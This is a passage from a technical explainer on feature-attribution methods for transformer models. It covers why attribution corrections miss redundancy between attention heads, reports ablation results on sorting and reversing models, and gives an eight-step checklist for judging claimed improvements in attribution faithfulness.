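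Frozen normalisation and split gates are not designed to correct for redundancy. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever a + b − 1 is above zero, and two heads contribute a = 2 and b = 2. Removing either head leaves 1, so the answer is still right, but removing both leaves −1, and the answer is wrong. Removing the heads one at a time therefore suggests that neither matters, while gradient × input gives each a score of 2. The corrections don't change these results because the sum contains no normalisation or product. GIM's softened softmax does address redundancy, but only between positions within one attention head.

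The example also shows that the gradient is not always the measure that is wrong. When Ye removed two components at a time from the sorting models, they lost 25.4 points without the pair that the gradient had supposedly overrated, and only 13.9 without the supposedly underrated pair. The reversing models showed the opposite pattern, with losses of 10.1 and 36.4 points respectively. The losses varied widely between models.

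Ye used the gradients of the weights instead of gradient × input and did not test any corrected method. The results show that single and joint removal can disagree strongly, but they do not show how much error would remain after the corrections.

### Checking a claimed improvement

1. **Look for a strong baseline.** For a model with SwiGLU, the comparison should include AttnLRP or another method that corrects both normalisation and products. Beating ordinary gradient × input is easy.
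2. **Check that only the backward rules differ.** Both methods should explain the same output, score the same layers and use the same replacement for removed parts.
3. **Include rankings that ignore the answer**, such as a random order or the size of the activations. If one of these does nearly as well as the new method, the test cannot support the claim.
4. **Read the results for each model and dataset.** One extreme value can dominate an average.
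5. **Set aside the data used for tuning**, and see whether the improvement remains on the rest.
6. **Remove parts from both ends of the ranking, with two kinds of replacement.** For tokens, these could be a blank and a word from a similar prompt. An improvement that appears with only one of them may be an artefact.
7. **Remove some of the top-scored parts one at a time and then together.** If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the single effects, leave-one-out is the wrong standard for those parts.
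8. **Use the completeness error to find mistakes in the code**, and a faithfulness test to choose between methods.
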